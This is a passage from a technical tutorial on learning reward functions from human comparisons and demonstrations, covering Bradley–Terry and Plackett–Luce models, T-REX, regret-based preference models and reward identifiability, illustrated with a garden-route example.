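In IRLE, one mistake by the evaluator can permanently exclude the right weights. RankIRL's slack terms and the regression on scores both tolerate mistakes, but neither estimates how likely a particular mistake is. Much of the later work on comparisons models this probability by assuming that people usually choose the better of two behaviours and err more often when the two are close in quality. It then looks for the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable.

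### From returns to probabilities

Suppose every trajectory has a positive strength s, and a person picks trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Bradley and Terry proposed this model of paired comparisons in 1952. Returns can be negative, so the version for trajectories uses exp(R) as the strength of a trajectory with return R. This gives

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

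The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁). It is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference in returns. Two equally good trajectories each have a probability of ½, and every extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The garden's routes have returns of −4, −5 and −7, so the owner's answers have these probabilities:

| Answer | Difference in return | Probability |
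|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.88 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.95 |

If the owner picks B over A by mistake, that answer has a probability of 0.27 under the true weights. The mistake is evidence against those weights, but later answers can outweigh it.

The model has no separate parameter for how careful the evaluator is. Doubling every reward makes the predicted answers more consistent, so the fitted weights reflect both how strong her preferences are and how reliably she answers.

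When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference in returns is w·(f₁ − f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the feature totals of the two trajectories. Multiplying the probabilities of all the answers and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood

ℓ(w) = Σᵢ log σ( w·(fᵢ⁺ − fᵢ⁻) )

Here fᵢ⁺ belongs to the trajectory the evaluator chose in comparison i, and fᵢ⁻ to the one she rejected. The function is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

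The evaluator's inconsistency helps determine the weights. Suppose the owner compares A with B 1,000 times and picks A 731 times, then compares B with C 1,000 times and picks B 881 times. The log-odds are 1 and 2, so b − 2a = 1 and 5a − b = 2, giving a = 1 and b = 3. Her error-free ranking of the same three routes showed only that b was between 2a and 5a. If she never made a mistake, the likelihood would keep rising as the weights grew, as it does in maximum-entropy IRL when the demonstrator always takes route A.

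### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same rule to longer lists. The evaluator picks the best item from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, an item's probability is its strength divided by the total strength of the items still available. For the owner's ranking of the garden's routes,

P(A, B, C) = e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) × e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) = 0.705 × 0.881 = 0.62

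With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The two models also agree on how likely one item is to rank ahead of another in a longer list. With three items, the probabilities of the three rankings that put A ahead of B again sum to 0.73.

A learner can also split a ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them, a common practice with language models. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.61 instead of 0.62 because the pairs are not independent. A ranking of three routes can't put A over B, B over C and C over A, but the pairwise product gives that combination some probability. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that both methods converge on the true weights, and that the full Plackett–Luce likelihood has the smaller error in large samples. In their simulations,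 the advantage was greater with lists of nine items than with lists of four. People can't rank very long lists reliably, though, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven options.

### A neural network in place of the weighted sum

Everything so far in this model needs a list of features. Nobody has a good list for a video game in which the learner sees only the screen. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, replace w·φ(s) with a neural network, r̂(s), which takes the state and outputs a reward. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), works like this:

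1. Collect some demonstrations, which may all be poor, and rank them from worst to best.
2. Pick two demonstrations at random and cut a random segment of the same length from each. Label the segment from the better demonstration as the preferred one.
3. Add up the network's rewards along each segment, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which segment has the preferred label. Adjust the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability that it gave to the correct label.
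4. After many such pairs, run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm with r̂ as the reward.

Cutting the demonstrations into segments produces far more training data. Twelve recordings of a game form only 66 pairs, but Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of segments from them, each 50 to 100 observations long. Some of the labels are wrong, however, because a good run can contain a bad stretch. In most of the Atari games, they required the better run's segment to start no earlier than the worse run's. Otherwise the network might learn from pairs in which the opening of a good game was labeled better than a late stage of a bad one. Short segments did not work at all for the racing game Enduro, so they compared whole recordings with most of the frames removed.

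T-REX learns the reward without the demonstrators' actions or a model of the environment. It solves only one reinforcement-learning problem, and the ranking rules out the zero reward. Its policies often outscored the best demonstration.

The ranking does not have to come from a person. In one test, Brown and colleagues recorded an agent as it learned a task and ranked the recordings by date, assuming that later attempts were better. According to *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up called D-REX imitates the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the imitation, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. Li and colleagues object that both methods use only the order of the trajectories, not how far apart they are. This criticism is fair when the labels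 come from a single fixed ranking. But if people answer the same question many times and sometimes disagree, the share of each answer gives information about distance. Li and colleagues instead obtain distances by assuming that trajectories from similar policies have similar returns.

### Asking during training, or never again

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method trained a reward network on the same loss two years before T-REX, but it collects comparisons while the agent is learning, whereas in T-REX people finish their evaluations before the agent starts to act. The agent acts, people compare short segments of its behaviour, the network updates, and the agent trains on the new reward. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) credits the method as the first to use a deep network for the reward, and adds that it needs many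 comparisons and a lot of interaction with the environment. Later methods also collect comparisons during learning, but reduce the interaction by storing the agent's past behaviour and relabelling it whenever the reward estimate changes.

TROFI goes further in the other direction and removes the agent's practice as well. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, were interested in video-game studios, which have large amounts of recorded play but often no reward function to go with it. TROFI ranks some of the recordings, trains a T-REX reward on them, and uses it to label every step in the whole dataset. It then trains a policy on the labelled data, without any new play. The policy π maximises

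λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

averaged over the recorded states s and actions a. Q is the predicted return after an action, and λ sets how much it counts. The second term penalises the policy for departing from what the players did, since the data cannot reveal what would happen if it acted very differently.

Sestini and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets of simulated robots walking, hopping and running. Its average normalised score was 85, against 83 for the same training with the true reward. However, they tried ranking 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the recordings, and the published scores match the best of the four for each dataset. Using any one percentage for all 12 datasets gives an average between 80 and 82, which is slightly below the true reward but still good, particularly for 5%. In a 3D game, the method scored 34.5, but giving every step the same reward scored 33.1, so this test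 is weak evidence about the learned reward. The rankings in all these experiments came from the true reward, and Sestini and colleagues left tests with people for later.

### What the gradient has in common with feature matching

With a linear reward, the link between comparisons and feature matching is visible in the gradient. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). If p is the probability that the current weights give to the evaluator's actual answer, one comparison contributes

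∇ℓ(w) = (1 − p)(f⁺ − f⁻)

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the difference in accumulated features. The weights hardly change if they already predict the answer with near certainty, but they move towards the features of the chosen trajectory if they gave that answer a low probability.

For maximum-entropy IRL, the gradient was the expert's features minus the model's. Multiplying out the pairwise gradient and regrouping the terms puts it in the same form:

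(1 − p)(f⁺ − f⁻) = f⁺ − [ p f⁺ + (1 − p) f⁻ ]

The bracket is the average of the two trajectories' features, weighted by each one's probability of winning under the model. So, as in maximum-entropy IRL, the gradient is the chosen trajectory's features minus the expected features under the model, but the expectation is over two trajectories instead of all possible ones. At the maximum of the pairwise likelihood, the gradients sum to zero, so the total features of the chosen trajectories equal the total expected under the model. Fitting comparisons is therefore a form of feature matching, restricted to the pairs that the evaluator saw.

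The choice of alternatives affects what the learner takes from each piece of evidence. Suppose the robot in the garden starts with both weights at zero. If the owner prefers A to B, the gradient is

½ × [(4, 0) − (2, 1)] = (1, −½)

The weight on flowerbeds falls, as it should, but the weight on steps rises, because A is the longer of the two routes. If the owner instead walks along route A, the model's expected features are the average over all three routes, and the gradient is

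(4, 0) − (4⅓, ⅓) = (−⅓, −⅓)

Both weights fall because route C is now among the alternatives the owner did not choose. An evaluator could supply the same information by also comparing A with C.

The pairwise gradient is also easier to compute. It requires only the returns of two recorded trajectories, while the maximum-entropy gradient requires an average over every trajectory the model might produce, recomputed each time the weights change. Because T-REX uses the pairwise gradient, it can train a large network without planning. For a network, the derivative of the predicted return with respect to the parameters replaces the feature totals, and the factor 1 − p stays the same.

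### A demonstration as a choice among all trajectories

Zhu and colleagues turn this resemblance into a formal argument. In maximum-entropy IRL, a trajectory's probability is exp(w·f) divided by the sum of exp(w·f) over every trajectory from the same starting state. This is equivalent to a Plackett–Luce ranking that stops after the first stage, in which someone picks a favourite from the full list. In the garden example, the probabilities of picking A, B and C are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, which match their shares of the owner's 1,000 walks earlier.

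The argument requires deterministic transitions, meaning that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. If transitions are random, choosing actions no longer amounts to choosing a trajectory. Suppose the owner sets out along route A, but the wind sometimes blows a gate shut and forces her to go the long way. The formula would treat the detour as her choice, and the learner would underestimate how much she minds steps. For problems with random transitions, Zhu and colleagues also analyse a version in which the person chooses one action at a time, with probabilities that depend on each action's long-run value. That version estimates the values of actions directly and the reward only indirectly.

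They go on to bound the error in the learned weights. With d features and n comparisons between trajectories, the error is at most proportional to

(1/κ) × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a small term for regularisation. Here κ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take for any comparison. It is tiny when some trajectories are far better than others, because people then give nearly the same answer every time, and the answers reveal little about the size of the gap. The bound measures error only along the feature differences that appeared in the comparisons. If no compared pair differed in flowerbeds, it would place no limit on the error in b.

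The bound for demonstrations is similar, except that it also contains the number of possible trajectories. Twenty decisions with two options each produce about a million trajectories, which makes the error bound about a million times larger. Making up for this would take about a trillion demonstrations. This is not strong evidence for comparisons, because the bound is only an upper limit and the proof doesn't show that demonstrations need this many examples. Zhu and colleagues say that treating each demonstration as a set of pairwise comparisons could improve the bound. Their bound was the first of its kind for maximum-entropy IRL.

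An accurate estimate of the weights does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the best action under the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner collects. An action that appears in few comparisons can have a badly overestimated reward, and a learner that maximises the estimated reward will favour such overestimated actions. They propose a *pessimistic* learner, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across all weights reasonably consistent with the data. In simulations of the same problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero as the data grew, while the ordinary policy kept losing.

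### Judging by return or by regret

People comparing segments may not be adding up the rewards inside them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. The other has just avoided a crash, with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher return because it ends before the crash, but most people would presumably say the second driver did better.

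Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which a segment's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. For a segment σ with deterministic transitions, running from state s₀ to state s_T,

regret(σ) = V*(s₀) − [ rewards along σ + V*(s_T) ]

V* is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from then on. The preference model is still logistic, but it uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in return.

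The first two steps of routes A and C in the garden both have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. After two steps along A, the owner can finish with a further return of −2, and her regret is zero. After two steps along C, her best option is to carry on for five more steps, for a further return of −5, since turning back would give −6. Her regret is therefore 3, and the regret model predicts that she will prefer the start of route A 95% of the time.

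The two models agree on the complete routes because all three routes begin and end in the same places, so their regrets of 0, 1 and 3 differ by the same amounts as their returns. The objection therefore applies mainly to methods that ask people about segments, such as the one used by Christiano and colleagues. T-REX also compares the returns of segments, but its labels come from the ranking of whole demonstrations.

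Another drawback of equal-length segments is that, if neither reaches the end of the task, a penalty for each step contributes equally to both and cancels out. Comparing returns over two-step segments of the garden would show how much the owner minds flowerbeds, but not how much she minds steps. Knox and colleagues found that the usual model performed catastrophically in tasks of varying length unless the learner corrected for this. In the regret model, a penalty per step does affect the answers, because it changes which route is best.

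To find out which model people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game with known rewards. The regret model predicted the workers' preferences better and tended to lead to better policies. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by return. The learner then learns the *advantage* of each action, which is how much worse it is than the best action available. In the garden, that would be a penalty of 3 for turning onto route C and nothing for the steps that follow. A robot that used these numbers as rewards would still choose route A, but the penalty of 3 depends on this garden's layout and would be wrong if someone moved a path.

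The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that the evaluator can recognise the best course of action. Knox and colleagues admit that this is less likely when she lacks expertise, yet one attraction of using evaluators was that they didn't need to be experts.

Another possible response is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of getting people to judge by a chosen standard, either return or regret:

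- *Showing the numbers.* Participants saw the return or the regret of each segment next to it. Their answers followed the displayed measure much more closely than those of a control group, and the learned rewards improved. This isn't practical, since it requires the true reward, but it shows that people's answers can move a long way.
- *Training.* Participants learned to calculate one of the measures and practised with feedback. Their answers again moved towards it. Rewards learned from the regret group improved, but those from the return group led to comparatively poor behaviour.
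- *Changing the question.* A reworded question shifted the answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some measures in some settings.

In practice, evaluators would have to learn the standard in one task and apply it in another, where nobody knows the true reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this, only training in return carried over to the new task, even though regret fits people's natural judgments better. The researchers suspect fatigue, and participants in the regret group did report more trouble concentrating.

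### When mistakes have a pattern

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in value. Real evaluators may make mistakes for other reasons, some of which matter more than others. Suppose the garden's owner answers as the model predicts, except that she presses the wrong button one time in ten. Fitting the model to many of her answers comparing A with B and B with C gives a = 0.73 and b = 2.24. Both weights are too small, but their ratio, 3.06, is close to the true ratio of 3.

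Now suppose she never presses the wrong button but overlooks the flowerbed on route B 40% of the time. She then prefers A to B in only 49% of comparisons. The fitted ratio falls to 1.9, and the robot starts walking through the flowers. More answers would only make the learner more certain of the wrong ratio. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this kind of error by letting attention vary by feature, as long as the learner can guess which features the person will notice.

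Experiments on label noise have given mixed results. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs in a simulated hopping task. They also had Mechanical Turk workers compare videos of Atari games, taking the most common of six answers for each pair and discarding ties. These labels were right only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Abdelkareem and colleagues, however, describe a benchmark in which a simulated evaluator can make random errors or give too much weight to recent events. Christiano and colleagues' method and a more efficient successor did well on it only when the evaluator made no errors.

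The logistic formula may matter less than the quantity that goes into it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated their main analysis without the formula, by checking how often people chose the segment with the better number, and the effects of showing the numbers and of training were still significant. They also review evidence that annotators who believe their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they think it should have. No choice of formula would solve this problem. On this view, a preference dataset is more like survey results than a measurement of fixed tastes, and the wording and setting of the questions affect the result.

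### Features that merely accompany the better behaviour

A reward can also fit every comparison while depending on the wrong feature. Suppose every route the owner has judged that crosses a flowerbed also passes a fountain. A network trained on her answers might learn to penalise fountains, and it would predict her answers perfectly until the robot found a flowerbed with no fountain nearby. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion* and compares it with a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents can learn to run right without learning to collect it.

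Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem systematically and found that it gets worse when the learner's input includes irrelevant features, when the preferences contain noise, and when the learner can observe only part of the state. Training a policy on the flawed reward makes the problem worse still, because the policy moves away from the kinds of behaviour the evaluator compared and towards poor behaviour to which the network assigns high reward. The same mechanism operates in Zhu and colleagues' four-action example, where the learned reward consists of four numbers instead of a neural network.

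T-REX shows some of these symptoms. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives from the network so that it couldn't base its reward on them directly. Even so, in Pong it learned to prefer longer games with close scores. A high score also doesn't prove that the learned reward is right. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly beyond the range of the demonstrations, but the agent did extremely well because it happened to find a way to score points repeatedly.

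The available defences all limit how far the policy can get from what people have judged. Collecting comparisons during training helps because the evaluator sees the strange new behaviour and can mark it down. Pessimism discourages the policy from relying on poorly tested predictions. TROFI's penalty for departing from the recorded actions has a similar effect, although Sestini and colleagues did not add misleading features to test whether it protects against them. With any of these methods, the network can learn whether the flowerbed or the fountain affected the judgements only if someone compares routes that have one without the other.

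Some theory now exists for partial observation, one of the conditions that Tien and colleagues identified. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that cannot see the true state. It estimates the state from past observations with an imperfect model of the environment, then calculates the features from that estimate. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and split the bound on the error in the weights into three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people provide more. The second comes from regularisation. The third comes from errors in the estimated states and shrinks only if the learner's model of the environment improves.

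## What each kind of feedback reveals about the reward

More demonstrations or comparisons reduce the statistical error in a fitted reward, but they don't always narrow the set of rewards that fit, as the owner's repeated walks along route A showed. *Identifiability* is how far an unlimited supply of one kind of data would narrow down the true reward.

### Differences that an expert never shows

Castro and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 of the RankIRL paper that an expert's behaviour can hide very large differences between the options she rejects. In their example, the expert makes a single decision in state s₀, where three actions lead to states s₁, s₂ and s₃. Suppose, for illustration, that the true rewards in those three states are 10, −1,000 and 9. The expert always goes to s₁. A reward of 1 for s₁ and 0 for the other two explains this behaviour perfectly, yet it assigns s₂ and s₃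 the same value.

Further demonstrations would not help, because the expert would go to s₁ every time. The learned reward works as long as s₁ is available. If something blocks the way there, an agent using that reward has no reason to prefer s₃ to a disaster. The proposition shows only that such a reward fits, and a particular algorithm might return a different one. But the algorithm could not learn how to order s₂ and s₃ from the demonstrations, while a single comparison between them would be enough.

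The same thing happens in the garden if someone locks the gate to route A. The owner's walks along A don't show whether B or C is the better substitute, but her judgment that B beats C does.

### Changes that leave the evidence the same

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to the reward would leave each of many kinds of evidence unchanged. If two rewards would produce the same evidence, no algorithm can use it to tell them apart. This ambiguity is harmless if both rewards also lead to the same result in use, such as the same best policy.

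The simplest such change is *rescaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. *Potential shaping* is less obvious. It gives a bonus for arriving at a place and takes the bonus back on leaving. Suppose the robot gains 10 whenever it reaches a bench in the garden and loses 10 whenever it walks on. No complete route becomes better or worse. In general, shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

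R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, the discounted added rewards sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the potential added on reaching each intermediate state is subtracted on leaving it. The potential is zero where a task ends, and in a task that never ends, discounting makes the first term go to zero. The return of every complete run from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

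A third change, which Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, matters when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose a shortcut across the lawn is dry half the time and muddy half the time. The owner's true rewards are 0 for dry and −2 for muddy, an average of −1. Rewards of −4 for dry and +2 for muddy have the same average. If she has to choose before she knows whether the shortcut is muddy, she would behave the same way under either set of rewards.

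The table below gives their main results. It omits the rewards for transitions that never occur, because no kind of evidence can reveal them.

| Unlimited evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A maximum-entropy policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noise-free comparisons of segments | Rescaling and, in some environments, any change that preserves zero and the order of the individual rewards |
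| Noise-free comparisons of complete runs | At least rescaling, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of segments | None |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Exact returns of complete runs | Shaping with zero potential in every starting state |

The result for optimal behaviour explains why Castro and colleagues' example is possible. A changed reward has the same optimal policies whenever some function Ψ satisfies

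E[ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a was already an optimal action in s. Ψ gives the value of each state under the new reward. Every other action has to fall short of it, but the condition doesn't limit by how much, so the shortfall can be 1 or 1,000.

A maximum-entropy demonstrator takes worse actions less often, so its action frequencies show how much worse each action is. These frequencies still don't reveal potential-based shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise states that expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can also vary anywhere the policy has zero probability of visiting.

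This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which 1,000 imperfect walks gave exactly a = 1 and b = 3. The reward there had only two weights, one for steps and one for flowerbeds. No combination of the two can express a bonus for reaching the bench, so the choice of features ruled out rewards with such a bonus, which the data alone could not have done.

### Why mistakes can carry information

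Surprisingly, the noisy comparisons in the table determine more about the reward than the noise-free ones. An owner who never errs prefers A to B every time, whether the difference in reward is 0.1 or 100, so the learner can infer only the order from her answers. An owner who follows the Bradley–Terry model errs less often as the difference grows, so with enough answers the learner can infer the difference from her error rate.

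Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies on the exact form of the noise and on asking about each pair many times. If the owner instead gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however far apart the routes are in value, even unlimited answers again reveal only the order of the routes. When her error rate does depend on the difference in value, the learner still can't detect rescaling unless it knows how sensitive her answers are to that difference.

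The result for segments also requires very flexible questions, such as whether one step is better than none. Most comparison data compares segments of equal length, where a constant penalty per step cancels out.

Questions about gambles, as in the drive-to-work example, can reveal the size of reward differences even if the owner never errs. Suppose she is indifferent between route B and a gamble that gives her A two times in three and C otherwise. The gamble's average penalty is 4a × ⅔ + 7a × ⅓ = 5a. Route B's penalty, 2a + b, must be the same, so b = 3a. Skalse and colleagues prove that noise-free comparisons of such gambles determine the reward up to rescaling and shaping with the same potential in every starting state. IRLE can use such questions because its evaluator compares the average results of whole policies.

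### When the ambiguity matters

A robot that stays in the first garden can use feature-expectation matching to do well without knowing b exactly. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that in a fixed environment, most of the kinds of evidence they study are enough to find an optimal policy.

Noise-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot must choose between route B and a gate that opens onto A or C with equal probability. The gate's average penalty is 5.5a, so B is better only if b < 3.5a. The owner has ranked all three routes, but her ranking only places b between 2a and 5a, so it doesn't determine which choice is better.

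Suppose the robot moves to a garden with two new routes. Route P has 10 steps and no flowerbeds, and route Q has 3 steps and one flowerbed. Q is better when 3a + b < 10a, or b < 7a. The demonstration in the old garden is consistent with both b = 3a, which makes Q better, and b = 100a, which makes P better. Adding the judgment that B beats C limits b to less than 5a, so Q must be better. With the true weights, the total penalty is 6 for Q and 10 for P.

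That judgment doesn't settle every new choice. In the garden where the robot could go around a flowerbed in eight steps or cross it in four, crossing is better only if b < 4a.

| Evidence from the first garden | What it shows | P or Q? | Around or across? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect walks along A | b ≥ 2a | Undecided | Undecided |
| The same walks, plus "B beats C" | 2a ≤ b < 5a | Q | Undecided |
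| Many comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model | b = 3a | Q | Across |
| Exact scores for A and B | b = 3a | Q | Across |

How much a comparison reveals about the reward depends on which routes the owner sees. If she had compared only A with C, her answer would have confirmed that she dislikes steps but would not have settled the choice between P and Q. The rescue robots had this problem when they used weights from the Walker, which had never crossed a door.

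A change in how the world responds to actions can do more damage than a change in the options. If the climate in the muddy lawn example becomes wetter, so that the lawn is muddy nine times in ten, the owner's true average reward for crossing falls from −1 to −1.8. Under the alternative reward, −4 for dry and +2 for muddy, the average rises to 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 2 = +1.4, and the robot starts crossing the lawn for its own sake. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function that fits all the original evidence gives the action that average.

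The theorem covers evidence that depends only on the long-run values of actions, such as the behaviour of optimal and maximum-entropy demonstrators. The theorem also requires a reward that can depend on an action's outcome. An evaluator who watches a dry crossing and a muddy one can say which was better, but a demonstrator has to choose before she knows whether her crossing will be dry or muddy.

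When the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping causes a similar problem. A learner might attach the bonus for reaching the bench to the action "turn left", because turning left used to lead there. If a gardener moves the path so that turning left leads straight to the house, the robot still gets the bonus but not the later penalty that used to cancel it.

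Economists also want to know people's preferences so that they can predict behaviour under conditions that have never existed. Rawat and Rust describe research on Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for researchers to measure the effect of a lower one directly from past data. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated drivers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated other tax policies. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such predictions depend on the model's assumptions about any preferences that the observed choices do not determine.

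### Demonstrations from several environments

A demonstrator can supply some of the missing comparisons if the learner changes the demonstrator's environment. If the gate to route A is locked, the owner has to choose between B and C, and taking B shows that b ≤ 5a. Amin and Singh apply this idea when they propose observing an agent in additional, well-chosen environments.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test of when two environments are enough. They assume that each expert maximises the same reward plus λ times the entropy of her choices. In one environment, with transition probabilities T, any function v is a possible value function, and the reward that goes with it is

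r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The learner can therefore choose one number freely for each state. A second environment gives another such formula, with its own policy, transitions and value function. Since both formulas must give the same reward for every state and action, subtracting one from the other leaves linear equations whose only unknowns are the 2|S| values of the two value functions, where |S| is the number of states. These equations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if their coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had already found an equivalent condition, but it was hard to check in practice.

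In a grid of 100 cells, observing two experts was enough to determine the reward up to a constant when one expert's moves went astray with probability 0.4 and the other's with probability 0.2. Observing two experts with different discount factors in the same grid was also enough. The constant would still matter in a task like the garden, where the routes differ in length.

In some environments, the learner cannot identify the reward however many experts it observes. This happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather or a stock price, changes independently of the rest of the state and the agent's actions. Rolland and colleagues show that the learner may still be able to find the optimal policy in a new environment, because different rewards can lead to the same policy there. In a grid with random winds, they could not identify the reward, but after observing experts under four wind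 distributions, they could find the optimal policy for any other distribution.

Limiting the reward to a few features helps here too. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. They could not identify an unrestricted reward from two experts. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and new investment, they could identify all three weights exactly from the same two experts.

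If demonstrations are expensive, the learner should also choose the environments carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner a fixed list of environments that share a reward but differ in their dynamics. The learner first requests demonstrations in each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose optimal policy is most sensitive to the weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. A robotics laboratory could vary the dynamics by changing an object's friction or mass, which is usually cheaper than having a skilled operator repeat the task.

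After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the list's length. The length of the initial phase required by the guarantee does depend on the list's length, although a much shorter phase worked well in experiments. The method learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. In environments outside the list, some error can remain even with more demonstrations on the list. The main guarantees also assume known features and a maximum-entropy expert whose level of randomness the learner knows. Villin and colleagues show that with a less suitable expert, the bound grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

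### Imperfect demonstrators and learners

Several poor demonstrators can sometimes reveal more about the reward than a single perfect one, if the learner knows how poor they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner is given an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best. The learner excludes every reward under which any demonstrator would exceed her limit, and keeps the rest.

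In the garden example, setting a = 1 fixes the scale. One neighbour takes route B and another takes route C. Someone tells the robot that B costs at most 1 more than the best route, and that C costs at most 3 more.

- For C, the best route must cost at least 7 − 3 = 4. Since B costs 2 + b, this means b ≥ 2.
- For B, 2 + b can be at most 1 more than the cost of A, which is 4. This means b ≤ 3.

Every remaining reward makes route A optimal, although nobody took it. Kim and colleagues prove that this can happen in general if the demonstrators together cover enough of the behaviour that would expose a wrong reward. Adding a demonstrator whose limit is correct never enlarges the set of possible rewards.

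They also construct datasets on which maximum-entropy and ranking methods stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the error bound for their own method can be made arbitrarily small. The garden shows how this can happen. An ordinary maximum-entropy learner given equal numbers of walks along B and C would conclude that A was the worst of the three, because nobody took it. Ranking the walk along B above the one along C would show that b < 5, which leaves open whether A or B is best.

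However, someone has to supply the limits, and they contain a lot of information. Saying that B costs at most 1 more than the best route is more like giving a score than a demonstration. An overcautious limit of 2 would allow b to be as high as 4, and an overconfident limit of ½ would exclude the true value of 3.

A demonstrator may also improve while being watched. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person who discovers the rewards by trial and error and an observer that tries to infer them from her actions alone. If the observer knows only that her average loss, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks to zero, it can learn which action is best but not how the others compare. Someone who chooses the same action from the start might strongly prefer it or be indifferent among all the actions. The observer can still do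 nearly as well as she does by copying her previous action.

The observer can learn more if the demonstrator continues to choose worse actions at a rate that depends on their value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is her current estimate of its reward and β is known. As her estimates approach the true rewards, the differences in the log frequencies of her actions, divided by β, approach the differences in reward. If she learns fast enough, the observer's average error over T choices falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, despite her inaccurate early estimates.

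In tasks with several states, the same method estimates the long-run value of each action relative to the other actions in the same state. Those values depend on where the actions lead. To use them in a changed environment, an observer still has to work out the underlying reward.

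## Experiments that compare the two approaches

Feature-expectation matching and learning from an evaluator both produce a policy, so an experimenter who knows the true reward can compare the methods by measuring which policy achieves a higher reward. Deciding how much data to give each learner is harder, because demonstrations and judgments take different skills and different amounts of a person's time, and there is no natural way to say how many judgments equal one demonstration.

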